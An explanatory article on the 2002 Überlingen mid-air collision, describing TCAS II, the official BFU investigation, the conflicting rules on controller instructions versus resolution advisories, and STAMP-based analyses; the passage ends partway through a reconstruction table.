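# The Überlingen collision in STAMP analyses: conflicting controller instructions and collision-avoidance advisories

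## Air traffic separation, TCAS and the STAMP accident model

The Überlingen collision was a mid-air collision between a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757-200 over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. In the last minute before impact, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, instructed them to climb. The Tupolev's crew descended, and the Boeing's crew also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed.

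Safety engineers have since studied the accident as a case in which two sources gave conflicting orders and nobody was in a position to notice the conflict in time. Several of these studies use STAMP, an accident model by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that treats safety as a control problem.

### How an air traffic controller separates aircraft

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart vertically or horizontally, and either is enough. Vertical separation uses flight levels, which are altitudes in hundreds of feet read from an altimeter with a standard pressure setting. Flight level 360 (FL 360) is therefore about 36,000 feet. Every crew at these heights uses the same setting, so a change in air pressure shifts all their readings together and the gap between two levels remains.

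Both aircraft were flying in airspace with a "reduced vertical separation minimum" (RVSM), which allows aircraft above FL 290 to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, half the older distance, if they carry suitable equipment. The Zurich control centre's manual required 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) of horizontal separation between aircraft on radar, according to the German federal accident investigators' report on the collision (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). This minimum rose to 7 nautical miles when the radar system ran in a fallback mode with fewer functions. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically could therefore cross directly above one another, but two aircraft at the same level had to stay 5 or 7 nautical miles apart.

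An air traffic controller applies these minima by comparing the radar screen, which shows aircraft's current positions, with control strips, which list each flight's planned route and level and its expected times at points along the way. At Zurich, the radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and the strips for that night's flights were available about 20 minutes before the aircraft entered Zurich's area. In a fully staffed sector, two controllers divide the work. A planner checks the strips for flights that will reach the same crossing point at the same level and warns a colleague, who talks to the pilots and gives one of them a new level or heading.

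Zurich also had a short-term conflict alert, ground software that follows radar tracks and warns the air traffic controller, but not the pilots, when aircraft are on course to come too close. A visual warning appeared on the controller's screen 120 seconds before two aircraft would come within 6.5 nautical miles and 1,500 feet of each other, or within 750 feet where RVSM applied. This left time for an ordinary correction. An acoustic warning sounded once the distance had fallen below 6.5 miles, which was only 1.5 miles above the normal minimum and already below the 7-mile minimum that applied in fallback mode.

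### How TCAS II works

The 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon prompted airlines and authorities to look for a last resort for when air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the development that followed in its 2011 booklet on TCAS II version 7.1. The agency chose the present design in 1981, and Congress made it compulsory on larger airliners after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. European states required it on larger airliners from 2000. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, calls the system ACAS in its standards. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried TCAS II version 7.

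TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It relies on transponders, the radios with which aircraft answer radar signals. A modern transponder, known as Mode S, broadcasts its unique address once a second. A nearby TCAS unit receives this address and interrogates the transponder on 1030 MHz, and the transponder replies on 1090 MHz. TCAS calculates the range from the delay of the reply, finds the bearing with a directional antenna, and reads the altitude from the reply itself. From a series of replies, it works out how fast the two aircraft are closing and how fast each is climbing or descending. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. If the other aircraft does not report its altitude, TCAS can issue a warning but not a manoeuvre instruction.

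The system measures danger in seconds. Its main quantity, tau, approximates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

tau (seconds) = range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3600

The BFU reproduces data from the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer that can be used to calculate an example of tau. At 21:34:42 the Boeing was 9.94 nautical miles away, and 14 seconds later it was 7.11 nautical miles away, so the aircraft were closing at about 728 knots. At that speed they would close the remaining distance in about 35 seconds, which is the tau at the second reading. They collided 36 seconds after that reading.

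Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds. This advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a symbol on the display, helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but does not order a manoeuvre. Below 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), which is an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The thresholds are shorter nearer the ground, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, they are 25 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 seconds for an RA.

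TCAS issues an RA only when both a horizontal and a vertical test are met, as the FAA explained in slides for an ICAO meeting in 2024. The vertical test uses the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. For aircraft in steady flight, which may never reach the same altitude, TCAS instead uses fixed vertical distances, which at the height of the Überlingen flights are 850 feet for a traffic advisory and 700 feet for an RA. Two aircraft in level flight 1,000 feet apart vertically therefore pass without triggering either advisory. TCAS also uses a fixed distance, 1.1 nautical miles for an RA, for aircraft that converge so slowly that tau stays large.

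According to the slides, an RA is not evidence that anyone has violated separation standards. At Überlingen, for example, the RAs came when the aircraft were 7.11 miles apart, just outside even the larger minimum for fallback mode. The air traffic controller and TCAS can therefore act at the same time, though the conflict alert should make this rare. At 728 knots, a visual alert with Zurich's settings would appear when the aircraft were about 31 miles apart, nearly two minutes before any RA. That is enough time for a controller to resolve the conflict before TCAS issues any order, but a controller who notices it late will give instructions in the same half-minute as TCAS.

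#### Choosing a direction and agreeing on it

TCAS chooses the direction of an RA first, then its strength. It projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and compares the results of climbing and descending. If one direction gives enough vertical separation (600 feet at the altitude in question) without the aircraft crossing each other's altitude, TCAS favours it. It then selects the mildest order that achieves that separation.

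The TCAS projection assumes that the pilots begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerate at a quarter of gravity, and reach 1,500 feet per minute. A crew that does this has moved about 700 feet by the end of the 35 seconds. One crew's compliance is therefore enough if the other aircraft stays level, and two crews moving in opposite directions end up some 1,400 feet apart. If the other aircraft moves the same way, the distance may hardly grow.

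Two TCAS units coordinate over the transponder link so that they choose opposite vertical directions. The first unit to identify the other aircraft as a threat chooses a direction and restricts the other unit to the opposite one. If the first chooses "up", for example, the second must choose "down". If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address changes its choice. The units repeat these messages every second until the resolution advisory (RA) ends. The agreement does not bind the crews, so it works only if both crews follow their RAs.

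#### Strengthened RAs and reversals

TCAS keeps checking the projected distance between the aircraft after the first RA. If that distance is too small, TCAS can strengthen the RA, for example from "climb" to "increase climb" (2,500 feet per minute). The BFU notes that the two units do not coordinate this step, so one crew may hear a strengthened RA well before the other.

A reversal is a later RA in the opposite direction: a crew that has been climbing on an RA hears "descend, descend now". It is meant for encounters in which the first RA is not working, typically because the other aircraft has manoeuvred against it. Version 7 introduced reversals for encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, under conditions that the BFU lists:

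- the new direction must promise more distance at closest approach than the old one, and more than 100 feet;
- the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction;
- at least 9 seconds must have passed since the first RA;
- at least 4 seconds must remain before the calculated collision.

The designers set these conditions to keep reversals rare, because pilots would lose trust in a system that often reversed its advisories. As a result, TCAS will keep its first direction in some encounters where that direction no longer keeps the aircraft apart. For example, two aircraft that descend together, never more than 100 feet apart in altitude, do not meet the second condition.

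TCAS II is not connected to the flight controls on aircraft such as these, so the pilots must switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. For this reason, the BFU calls the system semi-automatic. Safety studies reported by the FAA found that TCAS cut the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but that it would also cause a few of its own. Good results depend on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the RA, and on the pilot responding as the system's designers assumed. An accident like Überlingen can therefore happen even though TCAS has a large overall benefit.

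### The STAMP accident model

Older accident models mostly describe an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to the next. Prevention then means making parts more reliable or placing barriers between events. Leveson (2011) argued in *Engineering a Safer World* that this approach worked for the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past but no longer works for systems full of software, people and organisations, where an accident can happen even though no part has failed.

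In a handbook for one of the methods built on STAMP, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no single part broke and the fault lay in how the parts interacted. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that this would happen, but the false signals were not in the software requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

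STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) attributes losses to inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, and a safety constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. In one of the handbook's aviation examples, the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, and the constraint is that they must maintain it. A further constraint is that if aircraft do violate minimum separation, there must be a way to detect the violation and prevent a collision. The air traffic controller at Zurich had to enforce minimum separation, and TCAS was there to prevent a collision if separation was lost.

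#### Decision-makers, feedback and process models

STAMP usually uses "controller" for anyone or anything that enforces a constraint, including pilots, airline management, regulators and software. Since aviation uses the same word for the person at the radar screen, "decision-maker" is a clearer term for STAMP's wider sense.

In STAMP, every decision-maker is part of a loop in which it issues control actions (orders, settings or rules) to something below it and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its next action using a process model, which is its understanding of the state of the thing it controls. In a person this is usually called a mental model, and in TCAS it consists of the tracks and projections in the computer. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. If feedback is missing, late or false, the model becomes inaccurate, and a competent person or a faultless program can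 then issue a dangerous order.

A control structure joins such loops into one diagram, with the highest authority at the top. Orders point down and feedback points up. For a single airliner in 2002, the air traffic controller is at the top and sends instructions by radio to the pilots below. The pilots send back acknowledgements and reports, and radar gives the air traffic controller the aircraft's position and altitude. The pilots steer the aircraft, at the bottom of the diagram, and read its response from their instruments. TCAS is beside the air traffic controller, also above the pilots. It receives its own aircraft's altitude and the transponder replies of others, and it sends traffic and resolution advisories down to the pilots. A sideways line connects it to the TCAS unit in the other aircraft.

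TCAS had no direct link to the air traffic controller. The equipment could support an RA downlink, which automatically reports each RA to the ground, but this was not yet active in 2002. Controllers could learn of an RA only by radio from the pilots, when the pilots were busiest. TCAS also has no input for spoken instructions. If a controller tells a crew to descend, TCAS detects only the change in vertical speed once the descent has begun.

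The pilots are thus an overlap area, a part of the system that two decision-makers direct at once, and only they receive both sets of orders. Leveson and Thomas write that simply drawing a control structure can reveal such flaws, including cases where several decision-makers can send conflicting commands to one component that has no way to resolve the conflict. They also warn that an arrow in the diagram does not mean a command will be obeyed. An arrow from TCAS to the pilots means that the designers provided a way to send an RA, and the analysis has to examine whether pilots follow it.

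#### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and describe the list as provably complete. The separation of aircraft offers an example of each:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker does not give an order that is needed | The air traffic controller gives no instruction while two aircraft converge at the same level |
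| The decision-maker gives an order that creates the hazard | The air traffic controller tells a crew to descend towards an aircraft that is itself descending on an RA |
| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The air traffic controller gives a correct instruction when too little time remains to keep the minimum separation |
| The order stops too soon or lasts too long | The pilots end a climb before they have passed the other aircraft, or continue it into the level above |

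The definition of an unsafe control action must include its context. "Descend to flight level 350" is a routine air traffic control instruction that becomes unsafe only in certain circumstances. According to the handbook, analysts should state the actual circumstances, regardless of what the decision-maker believes. A proper entry would be "the air traffic controller instructs the crew to descend while the other aircraft is descending on an RA". The controller's unawareness of the RA is a cause of the unsafe action, which analysts address in a later step.

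#### STPA and CAST

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is one of two methods that apply the model. Analysts use it to find hazards in advance, ideally while a system is still being designed. They first identify the losses and hazards to prevent, then draw the control structure, then examine how each control action could be unsafe in any of the four ways. Finally, they work out scenarios that explain how the hazards could occur. Some scenarios involve unsafe orders and the wrong process models behind them. Others involve safe orders that nobody carries out, such as an RA that a crew does not follow.

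STPA analysts assume the worst case throughout and do not consider how likely a scenario is. They keep an unsafe action on the list even when there is a safeguard elsewhere in the system, since the safeguard may fail. According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons with older methods showed that STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent evidence, because Leveson and Thomas advocate the method and their handbook supports the claim only by citing presentations at STAMP workshops.

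CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) works backwards from an accident. In Leveson's account, the analyst starts with the events just before the loss, identifies the hazard and draws the control structure that should have prevented it. The analyst then moves up from the physical process to the people directly controlling it, and then to managers and regulators, examining which constraints were not enforced at each level and why. The analysis also covers communication between decision-makers and the organisation's gradual drift towards higher risk. Because analysts know the outcome, they can easily judge people's decisions by information those people did not have. Leveson devotes a section to this problem, known as hindsight bias.

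## The collision of 1 July 2002 and the official investigation

Nearly everything known about what information reached the crews and the air traffic controller, and when, comes from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. Analysts need this information to judge the crews and the controller by what they knew at the time. The BFU investigated with representatives of Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States and published its report in May 2004. Under German law, the investigation's sole aim was to prevent further accidents, so it did not assign blame.

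The investigators had better evidence from the cockpits than from the control room. They recovered the flight data and voice recorders of both aircraft. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's survived, and its memory held data on both aircraft. In Zurich, equipment recorded the radio traffic and the radar data, but not the picture on the air traffic controller's screens or the sounds in the room. The investigators relied largely on four interviews with the controller to establish what he saw, heard and believed.

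### Two aircraft at flight level 360

The Boeing was a cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. The Tupolev was on a charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, five of them in the cockpit. The commander, in the left seat, was flying the aircraft under supervision. An instructor in the right seat handled the radio and was, in the BFU's opinion, the pilot in command. A navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot who had no duties on this flight sat behind them.

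The Swiss air navigation service controlled this part of German airspace from Zurich under an agreement with its German counterpart. At 21:26:36 UTC (23:26:36 local time), the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to FL 360, as its crew had requested. The Boeing reached that level at 21:29:50. Its crew did not report this, and no rule required them to. The crew of the Tupolev, which was also at FL 360, first called Zurich at 21:30:11. The aircraft were then about 64 nautical miles apart, on paths that crossed at a right angle.

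The air traffic controller did not notice that the two aircraft were going to meet. Seeing this required comparing the control strips with the radar picture, because both aircraft had permission to fly directly to a radio beacon and no longer followed the routes on their strips.

At 21:33:18 the Boeing appeared on the Tupolev's TCAS display, about 27 nautical miles away to the left, and the Tupolev's crew discussed its position and height for well over a minute. At 21:34:36 their commander said that he could see it, and two seconds later that the display showed an altitude difference of zero. The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev yet. At 21:34:30 the Boeing's copilot, who had been flying, handed control to his commander and left his seat to use the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

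### The last fifty seconds

| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The air traffic controller begins to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend to FL 350 |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | His message ends; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The air traffic controller repeats his instruction |
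| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to increase its descent |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is at their two o'clock |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's first instruction took just under eight seconds and ended as the RAs began. The instructor had told the commander to descend before the message was over, and the commander was already pushing the control column forward when the TCAS advisory to climb came. To follow it, the crew would have had to reverse a descent they had just begun on the instruction of a controller who evidently knew about the other aircraft.

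The copilot, who had no official role, objected, "It says climb," and the instructor answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the control column back, and the descent stopped steepening. The BFU concluded that the commander was only adjusting the rate of descent, though it had considered whether he was reacting late to the RA or to the copilot's words.

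Nobody in the Tupolev had acknowledged the first instruction, probably because of this disagreement. The air traffic controller could not tell from the silence that the crew had conflicting orders, and repeated the instruction more urgently because they had not replied. This ended the discussion. The instructor acknowledged the instruction, the commander pushed the column forward again, and the rate of descent rose above 2,000 feet per minute.

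The controller then told the crew that there was traffic at their two o'clock, at FL 360. The Boeing was actually at their ten o'clock and about 400 feet lower than he said. The instructor searched the sky ahead and to the right in vain until the copilot told him that it was on the left. The controller may have reversed left and right, but he could not have read the correct height from his screen. The radar picture of 21:35:12 showed the Boeing at FL 359, which was within the tolerance for level flight. Its descent became visible only with the next picture, at 21:35:24.

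The Boeing's commander switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the RA, and the aircraft reached the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute after about 12 seconds. Because the Tupolev was also descending, TCAS then ordered a faster descent. The Boeing's crew complied, which reduced the difference in altitude between the aircraft. TCAS did not issue a reversal because the aircraft did not meet the conditions for one.

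Both crews were on the same radio frequency, so the Boeing's commander could have heard the controller instruct the Tupolev to descend. However, his own RA sounded during the last second of that message and probably took all his attention. His copilot was not yet wearing a headset. The Tupolev's crew did not react to the Boeing's report of a TCAS descent.

#### The three intervals

The RAs came 36 seconds before the collision, which was enough time for TCAS to work. (The BFU gives 35 seconds in its list of findings, but the times it reports for the two events are 36 seconds apart.) Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first RAs accurately.

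The air traffic controller's order would probably also have prevented the collision on its own. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at FL 360. The BFU agrees that the instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, although it came too late to preserve the required separation. The Boeing had also descended about 1,100 feet, enough to pass beneath the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level.

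The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the RA. The BFU considers this delay too long in general, but found that the crew had reported as early as they could. The commander was flying by hand without his copilot's help, and the frequency was busy with the controller's second instruction to the Tupolev to descend and its crew's reply. This exchange delayed the one message that could have revealed the conflict.

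Only 13 seconds remained before the collision when the report began. The air traffic controller's first instruction had taken almost eight seconds to speak, and the TCAS calculations allow a crew five seconds to begin a manoeuvre. Another instruction of the same length and the crew's response would have taken about 13 seconds together, leaving no time for him to understand the report or for an aircraft to change height. He could have spoken more briefly, but the BFU doubts that he could have averted the collision at this stage. The spoken report would therefore have been of little use as feedback, even if he had heard it.

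The pilots could not have resolved the conflict by eye either, because on a dark night at that altitude they had nothing against which to judge the other aircraft's height or path. The aircraft were also closing at more than 700 knots, and an aircraft on a collision course looks small until the last few seconds, when it appears to grow suddenly. About two seconds before impact, the Boeing's commander pushed his control column fully forward. One second later, the Tupolev's commander abruptly pulled back on his. The Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage, and the Tupolev broke up in the air. The Boeing lost most of its fin and crashed about 7 kilometres away.

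### The Zurich control room

Two air traffic controllers started the night shift at 17:50. At about 21:15, when traffic had thinned out, one of them went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, where he would normally have stayed until morning. Earlier rosters assigned three controllers to the night shift so that two could work while the third rested. Staff shortages reduced the number to two, but controllers still took the long break. Managers knew about this unofficial arrangement and tolerated it.

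The controller who stayed was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace. He had to do the work of both the planning controller and the controller who talks to pilots, along with some of the supervisor's duties, which he had not been trained to do. An assistant helped him with routine tasks but was not qualified to control traffic.

#### The maintenance work

That night technicians were changing the way Zurich divided its upper airspace into sectors. From 21:13 the radar system ran in fallback mode, in which it no longer matched radar targets to flight plans automatically or displayed the visual conflict alert. The controller remembered that fallback mode raised the required separation to 7 nautical miles, but he did not realise that the visual alert was off, and nothing on his screen indicated this.

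The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and almost two minutes before the controller gave his first instruction. The BFU calculated that he needed to give that instruction by 21:33:49 to preserve the required separation at a normal rate of descent, but he gave it a minute later.

The acoustic alert was still connected and went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. Later checks found no fault. The alert sounded only once, and nobody had to acknowledge it. By then the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend, so he would have learned from the alert only that the situation was urgent.

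The technicians also needed to switch off the main telephone system. The air traffic controller first refused, then agreed a few minutes later when the departing system manager assured him that it would be back in about 15 minutes and that a backup was available. The technicians switched off the main system at 21:23, and the backup then developed a fault.

Soon afterwards he had to handle a delayed Airbus A320 approaching Friedrichshafen, a regional airport. Neither he nor his colleague had known about this flight when the colleague went to rest. He set up the approach at the neighbouring workstation, which had a different radio frequency and map scale, and moved between the two. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time. Zurich's manual required a controller to give such an approach unrestricted attention. He also tried seven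 times to telephone Friedrichshafen on the faulty backup system.

After his second instruction, the controller saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend and considered the problem solved. The Airbus's crew called again, and he turned to the other workstation. While he was there, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent. The beginning of the report was unintelligible because both pilots had started speaking at once, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus. He told the investigators that he did not hear the report.

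#### The warning from Karlsruhe

Air traffic controllers at Karlsruhe, the German centre that was due to take over the Boeing, could see both aircraft on their radar. Their conflict alert went off at 21:33:24, 128 seconds before the collision and 85 seconds before Zurich's first instruction. From 21:33:36 they tried to telephone Zurich eleven times, and heard first a busy signal and later a ringing tone. Zurich had not told neighbouring centres that its telephones would be off.

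The main telephone system was working again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the air traffic controller that he could use it. The system recorded four calls before the collision, three of them from Karlsruhe, and he answered none of them.

Karlsruhe could also have broadcast a warning to the aircraft on the international emergency frequency. The rules required its staff to coordinate any such action with the responsible air traffic controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU thinks they were right not to broadcast. A warning would have caused confusion, and investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

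#### Safety management

A second system manager and a technical expert were on duty in the room because of the maintenance work and could have helped the air traffic controller, but he did not know what their tasks were and took the expert for another technician. The company had published a safety policy in October 2001 that called for assessments of changes to its systems, but nobody told its safety department about the work, and no assessment took place.

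The same air traffic controller had been involved in a loss of separation in May 2001, also while working alone. The company discussed the incident with him for 30 minutes and added a scale bar to the radar screens to help staff judge distances. The bar was one of the functions missing on the night of the collision, when the radar system was running in fallback mode.

The BFU is not consistent about the controller's workload. It concludes in one part of its report that he was not in a position to carry out all his tasks safely, but says in its summary that he could generally have handled three aircraft safely. Three aircraft are not much traffic, so the two statements are compatible only if the difficulty lay in the combination of posts, frequencies and failing equipment.

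### The rules on conflicting orders

The ICAO documents and the Tupolev's operations manual gave no clear direction for a case in which an air traffic controller's instruction and an RA contradict each other. The BFU examined the main texts in force on 1 July 2002 and criticised nearly all of them:

| Document | Rule | The BFU's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 (rules of the air) | Having the right of way does not relieve pilots of the duty to avoid a collision, including by manoeuvres based on RAs | It does not make clear what a pilot must do after an RA |
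| ICAO Annex 10 (technical standards) | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an RA | The rule is clear, but it belongs in a document on flying procedures |
| ICAO procedures for aircraft operations | TCAS assists pilots, who keep their "best judgement and full authority" | Pilots have a freedom of choice that is incompatible with the design of TCAS |
| ICAO procedures for air traffic management | After a pilot reports an RA manoeuvre, the air traffic controller must not try to change the flight path | The rule works only if the report arrives in time |
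| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow RAs; TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control | Readers may take "backup" to mean that air traffic control has priority |
| Tupolev's operations manual | Following air traffic control is among the most important means of avoiding collisions; manoeuvres against an RA are forbidden | It gives air traffic control the highest priority and does not address the priority of an RA |

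The Tupolev's manual contained the sharpest contradiction. One passage described TCAS as an additional instrument and gave air traffic control instructions priority over it. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" under the heading "recommendation to the crew". By continuing to descend, the crew followed the first passage but violated the second.

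Clearer guidance existed. A leaflet by the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European association of regulators, dealt with this situation and advised pilots to follow the RA, but it had no legal force for either aircraft because neither Russia nor Bahrain was a member. Eurocontrol's material was also clear but contained only recommendations. Germany's official flight information, which covered the airspace of the collision, told pilots who decided against following an RA never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

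Most of the detailed guidance therefore advised against manoeuvring contrary to an RA. The confusion was about whether an RA took priority over a controller's instruction. A pilot who believed that air traffic control had the final word could find support in the manufacturer's guide and the Tupolev's manual, and ICAO's operating procedures did not plainly rule this out.

Under the rules, an air traffic controller's responsibility for separating an aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre ended once the aircraft left its cleared path to follow an RA, whether or not the controller knew it had done so. Read literally, this meant the Zurich controller was no longer responsible for separating the Boeing from the Tupolev when he gave his second instruction, because the Boeing had begun its descent about six seconds earlier. He could not have known about the descent. The rule against interfering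 with an RA, however, applied only once a pilot had reported one.

Training did not fill these gaps. The Boeing's pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, but never with a controller's instruction that contradicted the RA. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course that combined theory with practice in a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, and according to the airline neither pilot had ever experienced a TCAS event.

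### The near-collision over Yaizu, January 2001

The same kind of conflict had almost caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing after take-off from Tokyo while a DC-10 of the same airline was approaching from Pusan in South Korea. According to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, a trainee air traffic controller had cleared the 747 to FL 390, and the DC-10 was flying at FL 370 on a course that crossed the 747's path near Yaizu. When the trainee noticed the conflict, he meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the order to the 747.

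The 747's crew followed the order. Their TCAS then issued a climb advisory, but the captain continued to descend (*JAL near collision report released*, The Japan Times, 2001). The DC-10's crew also descended, in response to an RA. Fullbrook (2002), in Flight International, put the closest distance at 10 metres. This matches the 747 captain's estimate of the vertical gap in his statement to investigators, quoted in Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. The encounter injured 88 passengers and 12 crew members on the 747.

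The captain's reasons differed from those of the Tupolev's crew. In Tokyo Weekender's retelling, he could see the DC-10 at his own altitude and feared that the 747 lacked the thrust to climb and might stall. Air traffic control mistakenly addressed an order to climb, which would have agreed with his RA, to flight 957. The 747 was flight 907, and no flight 957 was in the area.

In both cases, the controller gave a late instruction and an RA in the opposite direction followed. One crew kept to the instruction and the other followed its RA, so both aircraft descended. The Japanese case took place in mid-afternoon after a confusion between two flights, so the conflict between controller and TCAS did not depend on Zurich's night shift or maintenance work. In both cases, it depended on the controller noticing the problem so late that his instructions overlapped with those of TCAS.

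The problem was also public before Überlingen. In June 2001, The Japan Times described the contradictory orders and reported that Japan's transport minister was considering changes to the air traffic control system so that automatic collision warnings would improve communication between pilots and controllers. Japanese investigators wanted international rules to give collision-avoidance systems precedence over air traffic control, but Fullbrook's article on their proposal appeared only after the Überlingen collision. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still presented the case to pilots, with "follow the RA" as its most important lesson.

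### The causes identified by the BFU

The BFU named two immediate causes:

- Air traffic control did not notice the approaching loss of separation in time, and told the Tupolev to descend when it could no longer ensure the required distance from the Boeing.
- The Tupolev's crew followed this instruction and continued to descend after TCAS had advised them to climb.

It also named three systemic causes:

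- The aviation system had not integrated TCAS sufficiently. The rules and instructions of ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the operators lacked a common standard and were incomplete and partly contradictory.
- The management and quality assurance of the Swiss air navigation company did not ensure that air traffic controllers staffed all open workstations throughout the night.
- They tolerated for years that only one air traffic controller worked during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

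The investigators found no fault in either TCAS unit and judged that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. They could not determine why the Tupolev's instructor chose to follow the air traffic controller, but they considered it understandable that he thought his decision was right.

The causes that concern TCAS are in some tension with each other. The BFU argues that an RA has priority because of the system's purpose, so two opposite orders are not really a contradiction. It judges the Tupolev's crew by this principle in its second immediate cause, but lists as its first systemic cause that the available documents did not state the principle clearly. The investigators evidently considered this urgent, since they asked ICAO in October 2002, long before they finished their report, to make pilots follow RAs regardless of contrary instructions.

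The list of causes leaves out the maintenance work, the missing visual alert and the telephone failure, although the report describes all three at length. Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow, examined the omission for Eurocontrol in his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004). He rebuilt the timeline from the control room's point of view and matched each recommendation to the stated causes, but could not link four recommendations directly to any cause. Two called for better recordings in control rooms, in response to problems during the investigation. The other two concerned maintenance planning and the rerouting of telephone calls. As one possible explanation, he suggests that the investigators had only partly analysed the causes behind these two.

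Johnson mainly criticises the investigators for writing little about the risk assessment that should come before such extensive technical work. He agrees with them that the Swiss authorities had well-documented safety principles, but he found that the organisations lacked the staff and experience to apply them. As a result, they missed the chance to learn from two earlier incidents in which aircraft had come too close. According to the BFU, both happened at Zurich while one controller was running a sector alone.

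## The first STAMP reconstruction of the accident, 2004

The BFU's list of causes includes the Zurich centre's years-long practice of having one air traffic controller work alone at night, but does not explain how such a practice becomes established. The first STAMP study of the collision, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined that question among others.

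### Wong's thesis

Wong's *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident* (2004) concentrates on the air traffic controller and his control centre. According to the abstract, Wong first examined each component's role in the system and the safety problems connected with it. He then studied how the components interacted and how communication between them failed, and drew conclusions about the causes. Finally, he modelled the control room using system dynamics, which tracks how quantities affect one another over time, to see how the problems had developed.

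His recommendations agree with those of the official investigation by the BFU, and he added several new ones. The agreement is weak evidence for the value of STAMP, because the BFU made the same recommendations without it. The new recommendations would be a better test, but the abstract does not list them or the causes he identified.

Wong contrasts STAMP with event-chain models, which he thinks tend to concentrate on human errors and neglect the goals and motives behind them. Leveson similarly argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the best models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors in an accident, including social and organisational ones. This contrast is not quite fair to the official report on Überlingen, because more than half of the BFU's analysis deals with human factors, and much of that explains why people's decisions seemed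 right to them. STAMP's advantage would therefore have to lie in how it connects such facts.

Because the thesis's model centres on Zurich, it is better suited to explaining why the air traffic controller noticed the conflict late than why one crew followed his instructions and the other followed TCAS. The crews' responses depended on rules, training and authority in the two cockpits.

### A reconstruction from the official facts

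An analyst can apply the same steps to the facts in the BFU's report. The reconstruction below illustrates the method and is not a summary of Wong's analysis. It starts with five decision-makers, including the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company. The regulators are the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, which oversaw Skyguide, and ICAO, which wrote the international rules on TCAS.

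| Decision-maker | Safety responsibility | Unsafe control action | Flaw in the process model | Context that made the action reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or 7 nautical miles apart horizontally | Gives no instruction while a normal correction is still possible; later repeats "descend" to the Tupolev while the Boeing is descending on an RA | Does not realise that the aircraft will meet; later believes that the Tupolev's descent has solved the problem | The visual alert is off without his knowledge, a late arrival and a faulty telephone occupy him, and he has no display of RAs |
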